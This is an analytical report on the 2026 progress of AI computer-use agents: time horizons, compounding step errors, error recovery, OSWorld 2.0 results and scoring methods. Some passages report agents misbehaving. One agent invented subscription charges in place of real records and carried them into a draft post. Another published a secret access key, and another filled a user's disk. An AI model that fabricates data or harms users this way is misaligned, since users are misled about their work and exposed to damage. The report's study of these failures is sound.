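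These figures suggest that in 2026 the best time horizons on software tasks were still tens of times longer than those on computer-use tasks. The figures are too rough to show whether the ratio had changed since 2025. Computer-use agents passed the human score on OSWorld without clearly catching up with coding models, which were also improving. By mid-2026, the agents' time horizon had probably grown from a minute or two to about 15 minutes.

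### Why the ratio is rough

The software and computer-use tasks come from different test sets and were timed on people with different levels of skill. For software, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, while OSWorld's times come from students who were new to the programs. Regular users would probably be faster, and using their times would make the computer-use tasks shorter on this scale, and so the agents' horizons shorter too.

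METR also lengthened the OSWorld times to account for failed human attempts but made no such correction for software, because many people had failed there for reasons that do not apply to AI. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts would raise software horizons by 28 to 47%, which would widen the gap by about the same proportion. Systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimated rate of improvement in software is thus much more reliable than the estimated horizons, but the ratio between two domains depends on the horizons.

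The software tasks have changed as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones. The 27-hour result comes from new tasks with checkable answers. METR no longer considered measurements above 16 hours reliable on the older set, so the new tasks may account for part of the change since 2025.

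Human time may also be a poorer guide to difficulty on a graphical interface than in programming. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering five operating systems, found that people took the most actions on macOS, about 89 per task, but finished fastest there, in 165 seconds on average. On Android they took about 46 actions and 207 seconds. Waiting for a program to start adds to human time but does not necessarily make the task harder for an agent.

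Tasks that are quick for people can also be hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 44.4% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were hard for agents, and only 11.1% were easy. A person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent may click where the pop-up was in its last screenshot. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends in time horizons on software tasks carry over only partly to computer use.

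Even among software tasks, doubling the time a task takes a human does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They related difficulty to the logarithm of human time using a flexible curve instead of the assumed straight line. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

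If computer-use tasks followed the same curve, the sceptics' case would be stronger. Nearly all of the agents' rise from 97 seconds to 17 minutes would lie in the flat region, where a longer horizon takes little extra ability, while software models' rise from 100 minutes to 27 hours would lie entirely outside it. The gap in 2025 would then have been smaller than the 60-fold ratio suggested, and it would have grown since. However, Nguyen and Fithian studied only software, and the flat region may come from the tasks METR chose. Results for individual OSWorld tasks could settle the question, and METR put collecting them first on its list of future experiments.

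### METR's own caveats

METR described its individual results as noisy and was especially uncertain about OSWorld, the only benchmark of image-based computer use in the study and almost the only one with a short horizon. METR therefore could not tell whether domains that start far behind usually catch up or stagnate. Because it assumed the value of β for OSWorld, it also had no direct evidence of how strongly task length affected success there.

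They were more confident that benchmarks are usually easier than real work in the same field. A benchmark has to be easy to run and score, which also makes it easier for developers to train on similar tasks. People may also tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make AI as a whole seem to improve faster than it does.

Later data on real work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated time horizons on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how their staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability rather than measuring them directly, but the gap he found between benchmarks and real work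 is about as large as the one between software and computer use.

The comparison between domains would still hold if both horizons were shorter on real work by the same factor, but METR did not know whether they are. The little evidence available for computer use is less discouraging than Naam's figures. In Computer Agent Arena, Operator and Claude Sonnet 4 did at least roughly as well on users' own requests, which were mostly short, as they did on OSWorld.

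## Why do small error rates ruin long tasks?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because every step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest case, the agent gets each step right with probability *q*, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one, so it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *q*^*n*. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents take about 30 steps on a typical task from the original benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on the new one. At *q* = 0.99, the chance of completing a 30-step task is 74%, but the chance of completing a 318-step task is only 4%.

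If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, the longest task it can complete at a chosen success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln *q* steps. For an even chance of completing a 318-step task, *q* must be about 0.998, or one error in every 460 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks an agent can complete. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance at 693 steps. A test of single steps would barely show this improvement, though the agent could now handle tasks ten times as long. Compounding can therefore explain why agents that clicked and typed well in 2025 still failed at long tasks, but it also gives a reason to expect rapid progress on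 them.

### The half-life version

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to human working time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He found that METR's results on software tasks roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

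If an agent has a 50% horizon of *h*, the longest task it can complete with probability *p* takes a person *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. That is about a third of *h* for 80% reliability and about a seventieth for 99%. When Ord wrote, the horizons METR measured were doubling every seven months, so he estimated that agents would reach 99% reliability at any given task length about four years after they reached 50%. At the four to five months per doubling estimated above for computer use, that gap would be two to two and a half years.

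Measured reliability on short tasks was lower than a constant hazard rate predicts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them only three times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant rate in favor of a Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*), where *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t* and *c* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Fits to METR's data gave a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

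The table applies three curves to the 17-minute horizon estimated earlier for Claude Opus 4.8 on computer-use tasks. Each entry is the longest task the agent could complete at the required success rate.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Weibull curve (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 80% | 5.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
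| 90% | 2.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 99% | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 second |

The curves' time horizons differ by a factor of two at 80% success and by a factor of about 17 at 99%. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because METR's data can't show which curve is right. On any of these curves, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 17-minute task is far from dependable on tasks that take a few minutes.

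### Predicting long tasks from short ones

The two versions of OSWorld can be used to test the step formula. The leading agents complete up to about 83% of the original tasks, which take about 30 steps. That implies a *q* of 0.9938, or one fatal error in about 160 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0 when limited to one action per step. For that many steps, the formula predicts 14% strict completion, and the observed rate was 13.9%.

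The match between the prediction and the actual score is partly luck. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the leading agents score between 79% and 83% on the original test, and starting from 79% would lower the prediction to 8%. OSWorld 2.0 also has only 108 tasks, so sampling error alone is about six or seven percentage points either way.

The formula fails for Claude Opus 4.8. With one action per step, the agent averaged about 190 steps and completed only 18.5% of tasks, while the formula predicts 31%. It attempted the same tasks as Opus 4.7 with the same requirements, so taking fewer steps did not make the work simpler. When Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, it took 103 steps containing 482 actions and completed 20.6%. The formula predicts 53% if we count steps and 5% if we count actions. A step is evidently a poor unit for comparing agents that divide the work differently.

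Measuring task length in human time avoids that problem, but a constant hazard then fits the results much less well. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 1.6 hours, about 37 times the 155 seconds used above for the original tasks. If Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the short tasks, a constant hazard predicts that it will complete 0.835^37, or about 0.1%, of the long ones, but it scored 20.6%.

A Weibull curve through those two scores has a *k* of 0.60, the same as the typical value for AI agents on METR's software tasks. A curve with two parameters can always pass through two points, but *k* could have had a different value. The calculation treats all tasks in each benchmark as equally long, so the exact match is probably a coincidence. Still, the similarity suggests that success at computer use falls with task length in much the same way as success at programming.

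### What the formula leaves out

Some tasks are harder per step than others, so the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a single error rate would predict. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks and on 2% of steps in the other half. It completes 76% of all tasks at 30 steps and 36% at 318 steps. A single error rate fitted to the first figure would predict 5% at 318 steps. The agent's error rate is constant within each task, but it appears to become more reliable as it works because nearly all of its successes at 318 steps come from the easy half.

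Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. A mixture of tasks can produce a curve as gently sloping as METR's typical one even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Ord's declining hazard may therefore reflect the mix of tasks and be weak evidence of how agents behave during a task.

Zhao then tested directly whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Each step was a small calculation on the result of the previous one, and each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. A second model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the main cause. Long desktop tasks also give an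 agent more to keep track of, so it may make more errors on their early steps too, though Zhao tested only arithmetic.

Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked for a running total as new words arrived. When answering without reasoning first, nearly all the models got the first addition right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in larger models. Reasoning models were largely unaffected by these earlier errors, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 such steps in a single reply.

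That result is encouraging for agents built on reasoning models, but a computer-use agent's mistakes can do more than leave a wrong total in a conversation. A wrong click can rename a file, send a message or leave a form half filled in, and the next step then starts from that damaged state, however well the model reasons.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmark scores usually average over tasks, so an agent that scores 60% might always complete the same 60% of tasks, or it might complete every task 60% of the time. A user who can check the result and try again would prefer the second agent, but someone who leaves an agent to pay invoices overnight would prefer the first, provided they knew which tasks it could do.

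Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks. Agent S3, a harness running GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

Even so, failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Agent S3 reliably completed many tasks but was unable to do many others. Its success rate averaged 57.6% across three runs. If it had had that chance of success on every task, it would have completed 19% of the tasks in all three runs, but it completed 45.4%.

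The researchers looked for three sources of variation: randomness in the agent and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chose. The first column of scores in the table gives each agent's average for one run, and the other columns give the share of tasks it completed in all three runs.

| Agent | One run | Three runs | Cosmetic changes to the environment | Clarified instructions | Feedback after failed attempts |
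|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

Randomness in the language model explained only part of the inconsistency. When three smaller models were set to always choose their most likely output, two became more reliable and the third became less so. All three still failed on some runs of tasks they had completed on others. Cosmetic changes that didn't alter the task lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by more than five points.

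Clearer instructions helped all three agents in the table. When the researchers rewrote each request to spell out what the scoring script would accept, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose by 12 points. Some of its apparent unreliability therefore came from reasonable guesses that OSWorld rejected, in line with the faults Epoch AI found. Agents improved more when a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and let them retry up to five times. Both methods used information from the scoring script, which real users don't have, though they often know what they want and can say so when asked.

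Plans drawn from earlier runs had mixed effects. After two rounds of this guidance, GPT-5's score rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell by four points after the first round, then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect this was because Claude often solved tasks with code, and their automatic reviewer tended to miss the code's side effects. They also told the system which earlier runs had succeeded, but an agent in real use would have to judge that for itself.

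### The same small job many times

Even when no single item is difficult, errors compound in repetitive office work as they do in other long tasks if every item has to be right. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of OSWorld tasks. An agent that entered receipts with the same reliability would get a stack of ten entirely right only 16% of the time.

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind, such as filing expense reports, marking a class's exam papers and entering travel bookings in an insurance claim. Each takes roughly 50 to 200 steps. Handling one receipt or exam paper can take as many steps as a whole OSWorld task.

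Wu and colleagues report two sets of scores. The best agent, GPT-5.4, averaged 68% in one and 51% in the other, while people averaged about 89% and 80%. People also make mistakes when they process a pile of receipts, but GPT-5.4 trailed them by 21 and 28 points, even though it had passed the human score on OSWorld's short tasks. The next-best system, a harness running GPT-5, averaged 34% and 23%.

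The items also affect one another. A receipt entered in the wrong row can displace the next one, and a single wrong amount makes the final total wrong. Wu and colleagues tried having one program assign each item to a separate agent. This did not help, because all the agents worked on the same form and each inherited the mistakes of those before it. Each agent started without a long history to confuse it, so the result suggests that a crowded memory was not the main problem. A human demonstration of how to handle a few items worked better than dividing the work.

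### Can agents notice and undo their mistakes?

People correct most of their errors, but the formula treats every error as permanent. A clerk who types the wrong amount usually notices and corrects it. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). At *q* = 0.99, repairing four errors in five raises the success rate over 318 steps from 4% to 53%.

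The decline is then still exponential, but with a half-life five times as long. An agent avoids this exponential decline only if it can also catch old errors, for instance by comparing the finished work with the instructions and correcting any mistakes. Its success would depend mainly on how well it checks its work. People may already work somewhat like this. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours, where a constant hazard predicts about 6%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but he adds that pooling people of different ability would also flatten the curve.

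Three studies in 2026 examined how well computer-use agents recover from mistakes. Bu, Liu and colleagues (*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, 2026) collected failed runs on OSWorld, found the decisive mistake in each and removed any unrelated earlier ones. They then replayed each run to just past the mistake, or a few steps further, and let an agent take over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake, but only 33.5% when it took over five steps later. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 23.4% to 11.2%, and it recognized that something was wrong in only about a third of cases.

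Failed runs are harder to rescue on longer tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on tasks averaging more than 60 steps. Agents took over their own failed runs at points up to 25 steps after the mistake. GPT-5.5 rescued 21.7% of these runs and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. No agent rescued a run when it took over 25 steps after the mistake, by which time the screenshot showing the mistake was no longer among the 20 images the harness kept.

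In one of these runs, the agent had to audit a user's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment records and invented the charges. It saved the invented figures in a memo and, 50 steps later, put them in a draft post on a networking site. Correcting the post would have left the memo wrong, and the agent could no longer see the screen where the error began.

Such errors are hard to notice because the screen still looks normal. Only 19% of the root causes were slips, such as a wrong click or a typing mistake. The rest were mostly misreadings, bad plans and decisions to stop too soon, and 60% of these became apparent only at the final step. When agents took over immediately, they repaired 48 errors without help, 33 of which were slips. No agent repaired a planning error without help.

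Hu and colleagues also gave the agents hints. GPT-5.5's recovery rate rose by 6 points when they told it that it had made an error, and by 20 points, to 42%, when they told it where the error was. Finding the error was thus a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed to recover more often than not even after being told where it was.

These rates probably understate how well agents recover in general, because both studies begin with failed runs and so leave out the mistakes that agents fixed on the way to success. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of Hu and colleagues' tasks when it started from the beginning, and its recovery figure comes only from the 27 failures. Still, *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tested whether agents could return the computer to an earlier state, also found that they lacked both the tendency and the ability to recover unprompted. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents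 devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair.

Training can improve recovery from mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, which raised its recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.3% and its score on complete tasks from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on error-free examples raised the task score to only 13.8% and left recovery unchanged. The model trained on repairs still never recovered once 20 or more steps had passed since the mistake, so an agent may also need a better record of what it has done.

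A harness can catch some errors before they spread, without any change to the model. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Huawei's openJiuwen team, 2026) describes one that reports whether each desktop action worked and returns a fresh image of the window. It also lets the agent read saved files back from the disk. An agent using this harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, 10.1 points above Anthropic's own agent using the same model. Not all of the gain came from catching errors, because the harness also checks at the start whether a task is possible and follows about two dozen rules, most of which the team wrote after seeing particular failures. If the lower error rate held over 318 steps, the simple formula would predict 49% success instead of 15%. But the team tested the harness on OSWorld-Verified, where most tasks are too short for a mistake to stay hidden for long.

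## Can agents finish computer work that takes a person hours?

Agents have far more opportunity to lose track of something in OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, than in the original OSWorld, whose tasks take two minutes. When XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, no agent finished more than about a fifth of its 108 tasks. By the autumn, the best published rate had doubled, although developers were by then using several versions of the test and two very different scoring methods.

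### How OSWorld 2.0 works

Office work often depends on information missing from the request, such as an old email, a line in a bank statement or a rule in a policy document. To reproduce this, the researchers built 31 websites, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal, and filled them with consistent records about an invented user. Because they host the sites themselves, they can reset them before each run and avoid the redesigns and bot checks that broke some of the original OSWorld tasks. The agents also use desktop programs, such as LibreOffice, the video editor Shotcut and the design program FreeCAD.

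A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners also produced good tasks but cost too much to do at scale, and a language model's suggestions tended to string unrelated operations together. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible and that the scoring matched the request. Most of the tasks are therefore careful imitations of professional work, written by people outside the profession.

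Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, quotes the request from one benchmark task: "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." A guide to the expense rules is already open, and the agent must read it for account codes and upload requirements before filling in an old-fashioned claims portal. The receipts and e-tickets are in the user's Gmail, and the matching travel charges are in the bank account. Some receipts are cluttered, so the agent must work out which amount to claim. The portal also requires employee details that the user has not supplied, which the agent can find only in an earlier expense report.

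While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim, so it has to recheck entries it has already made. It must also notice inconsistencies in the evidence and ask the user about them before submitting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task, so an agent that doesn't ask never gets the missing information. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent asks, and ten change while the agent is working.

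When the agent stops, scripts compare the final state of the files and websites with a list of checkpoints, an average of about 27 per task. Language models grade what scripts cannot, such as whether an email suits its context, but these checks account for only 11.5% of the total score. Strict completion requires passing every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed.

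### The first results

The table gives some of *OSWorld 2.0*'s results with a limit of 500 steps. The first three agents could send several actions in one step. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the strict completion rate, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

| Agent | Strict completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
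| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt, or about $45 for each hour that the median task takes a person. It left something missing or wrong in four out of five tasks, and someone would have had to check every task to find the ones with errors.

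Raising the step limit above 300 brought little or no improvement. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 13% with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, scored 4.6% with a limit of 150, 13% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. Most of its remaining failures probably weren't caused by a shortage of steps.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models plotted completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the tasks that take longer.

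The zero success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing 108 tasks among several time bands leaves few in each. An agent with a true success rate of 8% would fail every task in a set of 12 more than a third of the time. The results on shorter tasks are more informative. The agents failed more than three quarters of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, so length cannot have been their only problem.

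### Why the agents left tasks unfinished

The agents' main difficulty was now keeping track of the job as a whole, rather than clicking. The researchers read through the runs and found that the agents usually performed individual actions well, both in the interface and in code.

In one task, the agent must record approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues send messages in the team chat. Partway through, one message replaces an original rule, and a second then revises the budget and vendor restrictions. Agents tended to keep following the rules they had read first. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed a colleague's approval for Salesforce. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook file's XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the new purchases after the existing ones.

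Agents scored lowest where success depended on hidden state, meaning relevant facts that the instructions do not supply. They had trouble inferring such facts, keeping track of them across many records, choosing between sources that disagreed, and updating them when something changed. In the expense claim, Claude Opus 4.7 retained much of the evidence across a long series of screens but submitted the claim with the wrong daily allowance and attachments. The researchers attribute such losses to the way agents store what they have learned. Agents often keep it only in their reasoning, which they compress as the task goes on, losing exact amounts and file names.

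Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In one task, the weaker agents submitted a student visa application without the required financial evidence, even though the simulated user could answer questions.

Agents rarely checked their work after submitting it. Verification took up about 10% of their activity, and recovery and repair took up less than 7%. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% of its activity on recovery and about 3% on repair. The agents left mistakes in at least four fifths of the tasks, so these low figures don't mean that they had little to fix. The researchers conclude that better self-monitoring should bring large gains on long tasks. Hu and colleagues' experiments give this some support, because GPT-5.5 rescued about twice as many failed runs when it was told where the error was.

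The benchmark's more unusual features seem to explain little of the failure. On the ten tasks that change midway, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had partial scores of 45 to 46%, compared with about 49% on the whole test. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude on tasks that require precise visual layout (51.2% to 43.9%), while Claude did better on tasks where the model had to ask the user something (52.0% to 43.1%). There were only six tasks of that second kind, too few to be sure Claude is better at them.

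OSWorld 2.0 also tests programming to some extent, as the original did. Code, APIs and direct file edits made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity. Claude Opus 4.7 used code and the graphical interface equally, at about 37% each. The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by using a browser's programming functions to extract information the page did not display. These shortcuts saved steps but failed when the result had to work in a particular program. In a video-editing task, GPT-5.5 produced a video that resembled the target but lacked the editable timeline the user needed.

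An agent can also pass a task's checkpoints and still harm the user. One agent uploaded a project to the code-sharing site GitLab with a secret access key in one of its files. Another found about 398 MB of free space on the computer but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. The benchmark scores safety separately from completion, so an agent could in principle receive full marks for completing a task even if it published a secret key.

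### Scores since June

Later results come from several versions of the test. XLANG Lab released revised tasks in August, along with an offline set containing only the tasks that work without internet access. OSWorld 2.1 is a newer version. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical report published with the model, gives results for three models on the August tasks with further corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, uses the August offline set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, uses the offline set of OSWorld 2.1.

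| Agent | Version of the test | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August, with further corrections | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August, with further corrections | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August, with further corrections | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August, offline set | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August, offline set | – | 72.6% |
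| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline set | – | 89.3% |

Some of the rise came from changes to the test. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic had reported partial scores of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.1% for Claude Fable 5 before the corrections. On the corrected tasks, Opus 5 scored about five points higher and Fable 5 about seven. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 23 points, much more than either gain, so most of the improvement was probably real. Anthropic also notes that Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task its safety filters interrupted, which would lower its overall score.

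OpenAI left Fable 5.1's result out of its comparison because of the modified tasks and grading. It instead compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5, using a score for Opus 5 that the benchmark's designers had reproduced on the offline set. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4 points higher. In a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times are shorter than the 1.6 hours a person takes on the median task, although the offline set may have a different median.

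Costs have fallen too. Steel.dev lists Simular's agent Sai at $15.70 per task and 28.25% strict completion. That is $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reported this result itself.

### What a partial score leaves open

Claude Fable 5.2's 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 is the share of available credit it earned. The best agents have similar scores on the original OSWorld, but those scores are the share of tasks completed. An expense claim with 26 of 27 items right earns most of the credit on OSWorld 2.1, but the finance department will send it back if the wrong item is the amount.

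Partial scores and strict completion rates do not always rank agents the same way. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning setting from "high" to "xhigh" increased its partial score from 68.9% to 73.1%, but its strict completion rate fell from 36.9% to 33.3%. That drop is about four tasks and may be due to chance. Even so, someone who saw only the partial scores would have reported a clear improvement.

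A partial score cannot be converted into a strict one without knowing how close the agent came on the tasks it didn't finish. If *P* is the partial score, *S* is strict completion and *u* is the average partial score on unfinished tasks, then

*P* = *S* + (1 − *S*)*u*, so *S* = (*P* − *u*)/(1 − *u*).

Claude Fable 5.1 earned an average of about 62% of the credit on tasks it didn't finish. If Claude Fable 5.2 did the same, its overall score of 89.3% would imply that it fully completed about 72% of tasks. If it averaged 80% on unfinished tasks, it would have fully completed only 47%. This average tends to rise as agents improve, and it was 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June, so the 47% estimate is quite possible.

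The two measures can differ widely on a benchmark of legal work. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, wrote more than 1,200 tasks in which an agent reads a set of documents and drafts what a partner has asked for. The median task has 56 criteria. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria in the average task but met all of them in only 19.1% of tasks.

The highest strict score on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard is 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting. The leaderboard also lists the model at 31.43% with the same setting and tools, which Steel.dev identifies as an independent run by Snorkel AI, a research partner on the benchmark. The difference is equivalent to 14 of the 108 tasks. Task revisions are a likely cause, because Steel.dev warns that published rankings often mix the June and August releases.

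Researchers disagree about which measure to emphasize. Epoch AI charts strict completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it distinguishes them better. Strict completion is more relevant to forecasts about AI replacing office workers, since an employer wants to hand over a job without redoing it. But we shouldn't assume that people would score 100%. They completed only 72% of the much shorter tasks in the original OSWorld, and a busy clerk might also miss one of 27 details.

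By the method used earlier to estimate time horizons, Claude Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7% on 1.6-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about 65 minutes, up from 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Because this score is so close to 50%, any slope β from 0.4 to 1.0 gives a horizon between 54 and 76 minutes. The two leaderboard results for Claude Opus 5 would give 39 and 74 minutes.

METR's longest software horizon, published in November, was 27 hours, roughly 20 to 40 times as long as these estimates. In mid-2025 the ratio was about 60. Computer-use agents may therefore have started to catch up with coding models during 2026. However, the corrections to OSWorld 2.0 account for some of the change, and METR had switched to different software tasks.

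These gains may also be narrower than they appear, because OSWorld 2.0 runs only on the Ubuntu operating system. *OS-Omni* has much shorter tasks but also covers phones and other desktop systems. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of its tasks, and people completed 77.3%. The leading models beat people on Linux, which includes Ubuntu. But on macOS the best agent completed 54.2%, almost 26 points below people, and on iPhones the best completed 41.7%, more than 33 points below. Many familiar desktop benchmarks use Ubuntu, so developers have had more opportunity to practise on it. Agents will probably do worse in offices that use other systems than their OSWorld scores suggest.

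### Tests of whole jobs

Other benchmarks measure whether an agent can finish professional work by any means, with or without a graphical interface. They help separate difficulty using screens from difficulty with long jobs in general.

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, including a customer database, Slack and Google Workspace. The agent reaches all of them through APIs rather than a screen. It receives one instruction, based on a pattern in the real workflows of Zapier's customers. It must find the right API functions, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, follow several layers of company policy and ignore planted distractions. A task counts as completed only if every change to the company's records is correct.

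Claude Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of these tasks, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18.1%. These rates are in the same range as strict completion rates on OSWorld 2.0, even though these tasks didn't require agents to use a graphical interface. The two sets of tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but if using a graphical interface were the main obstacle, agents should have done far better on these tasks.

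Agents do much better on simpler work of the same kind. In Toolathlon Verified, agents use more than 600 ready-made tools across 32 applications. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 77.8% of the tasks in about 24 rounds each. It was fairly consistent, completing 73.1% of them in all three attempts. The number of linked decisions and rules seems to matter more than whether the agent works through a screen or an API.

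Agents' Last Exam contains long professional tasks from many fields. OpenAI lists it under "Computer Use", but *OSWorld 2.0* points out that only 34% of the exam's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. In the rest, agents work mainly through commands, code, files and web access. A high score is therefore weak evidence of skill with a mouse and keyboard.

OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. A ranking by pass rate that accompanies the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists the model at 34.2% on the same exam, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2%. The 25-point gap suggests that OpenAI's figure includes partial credit. If so, agents complete about the same share of these tasks as of those in AutomationBench.

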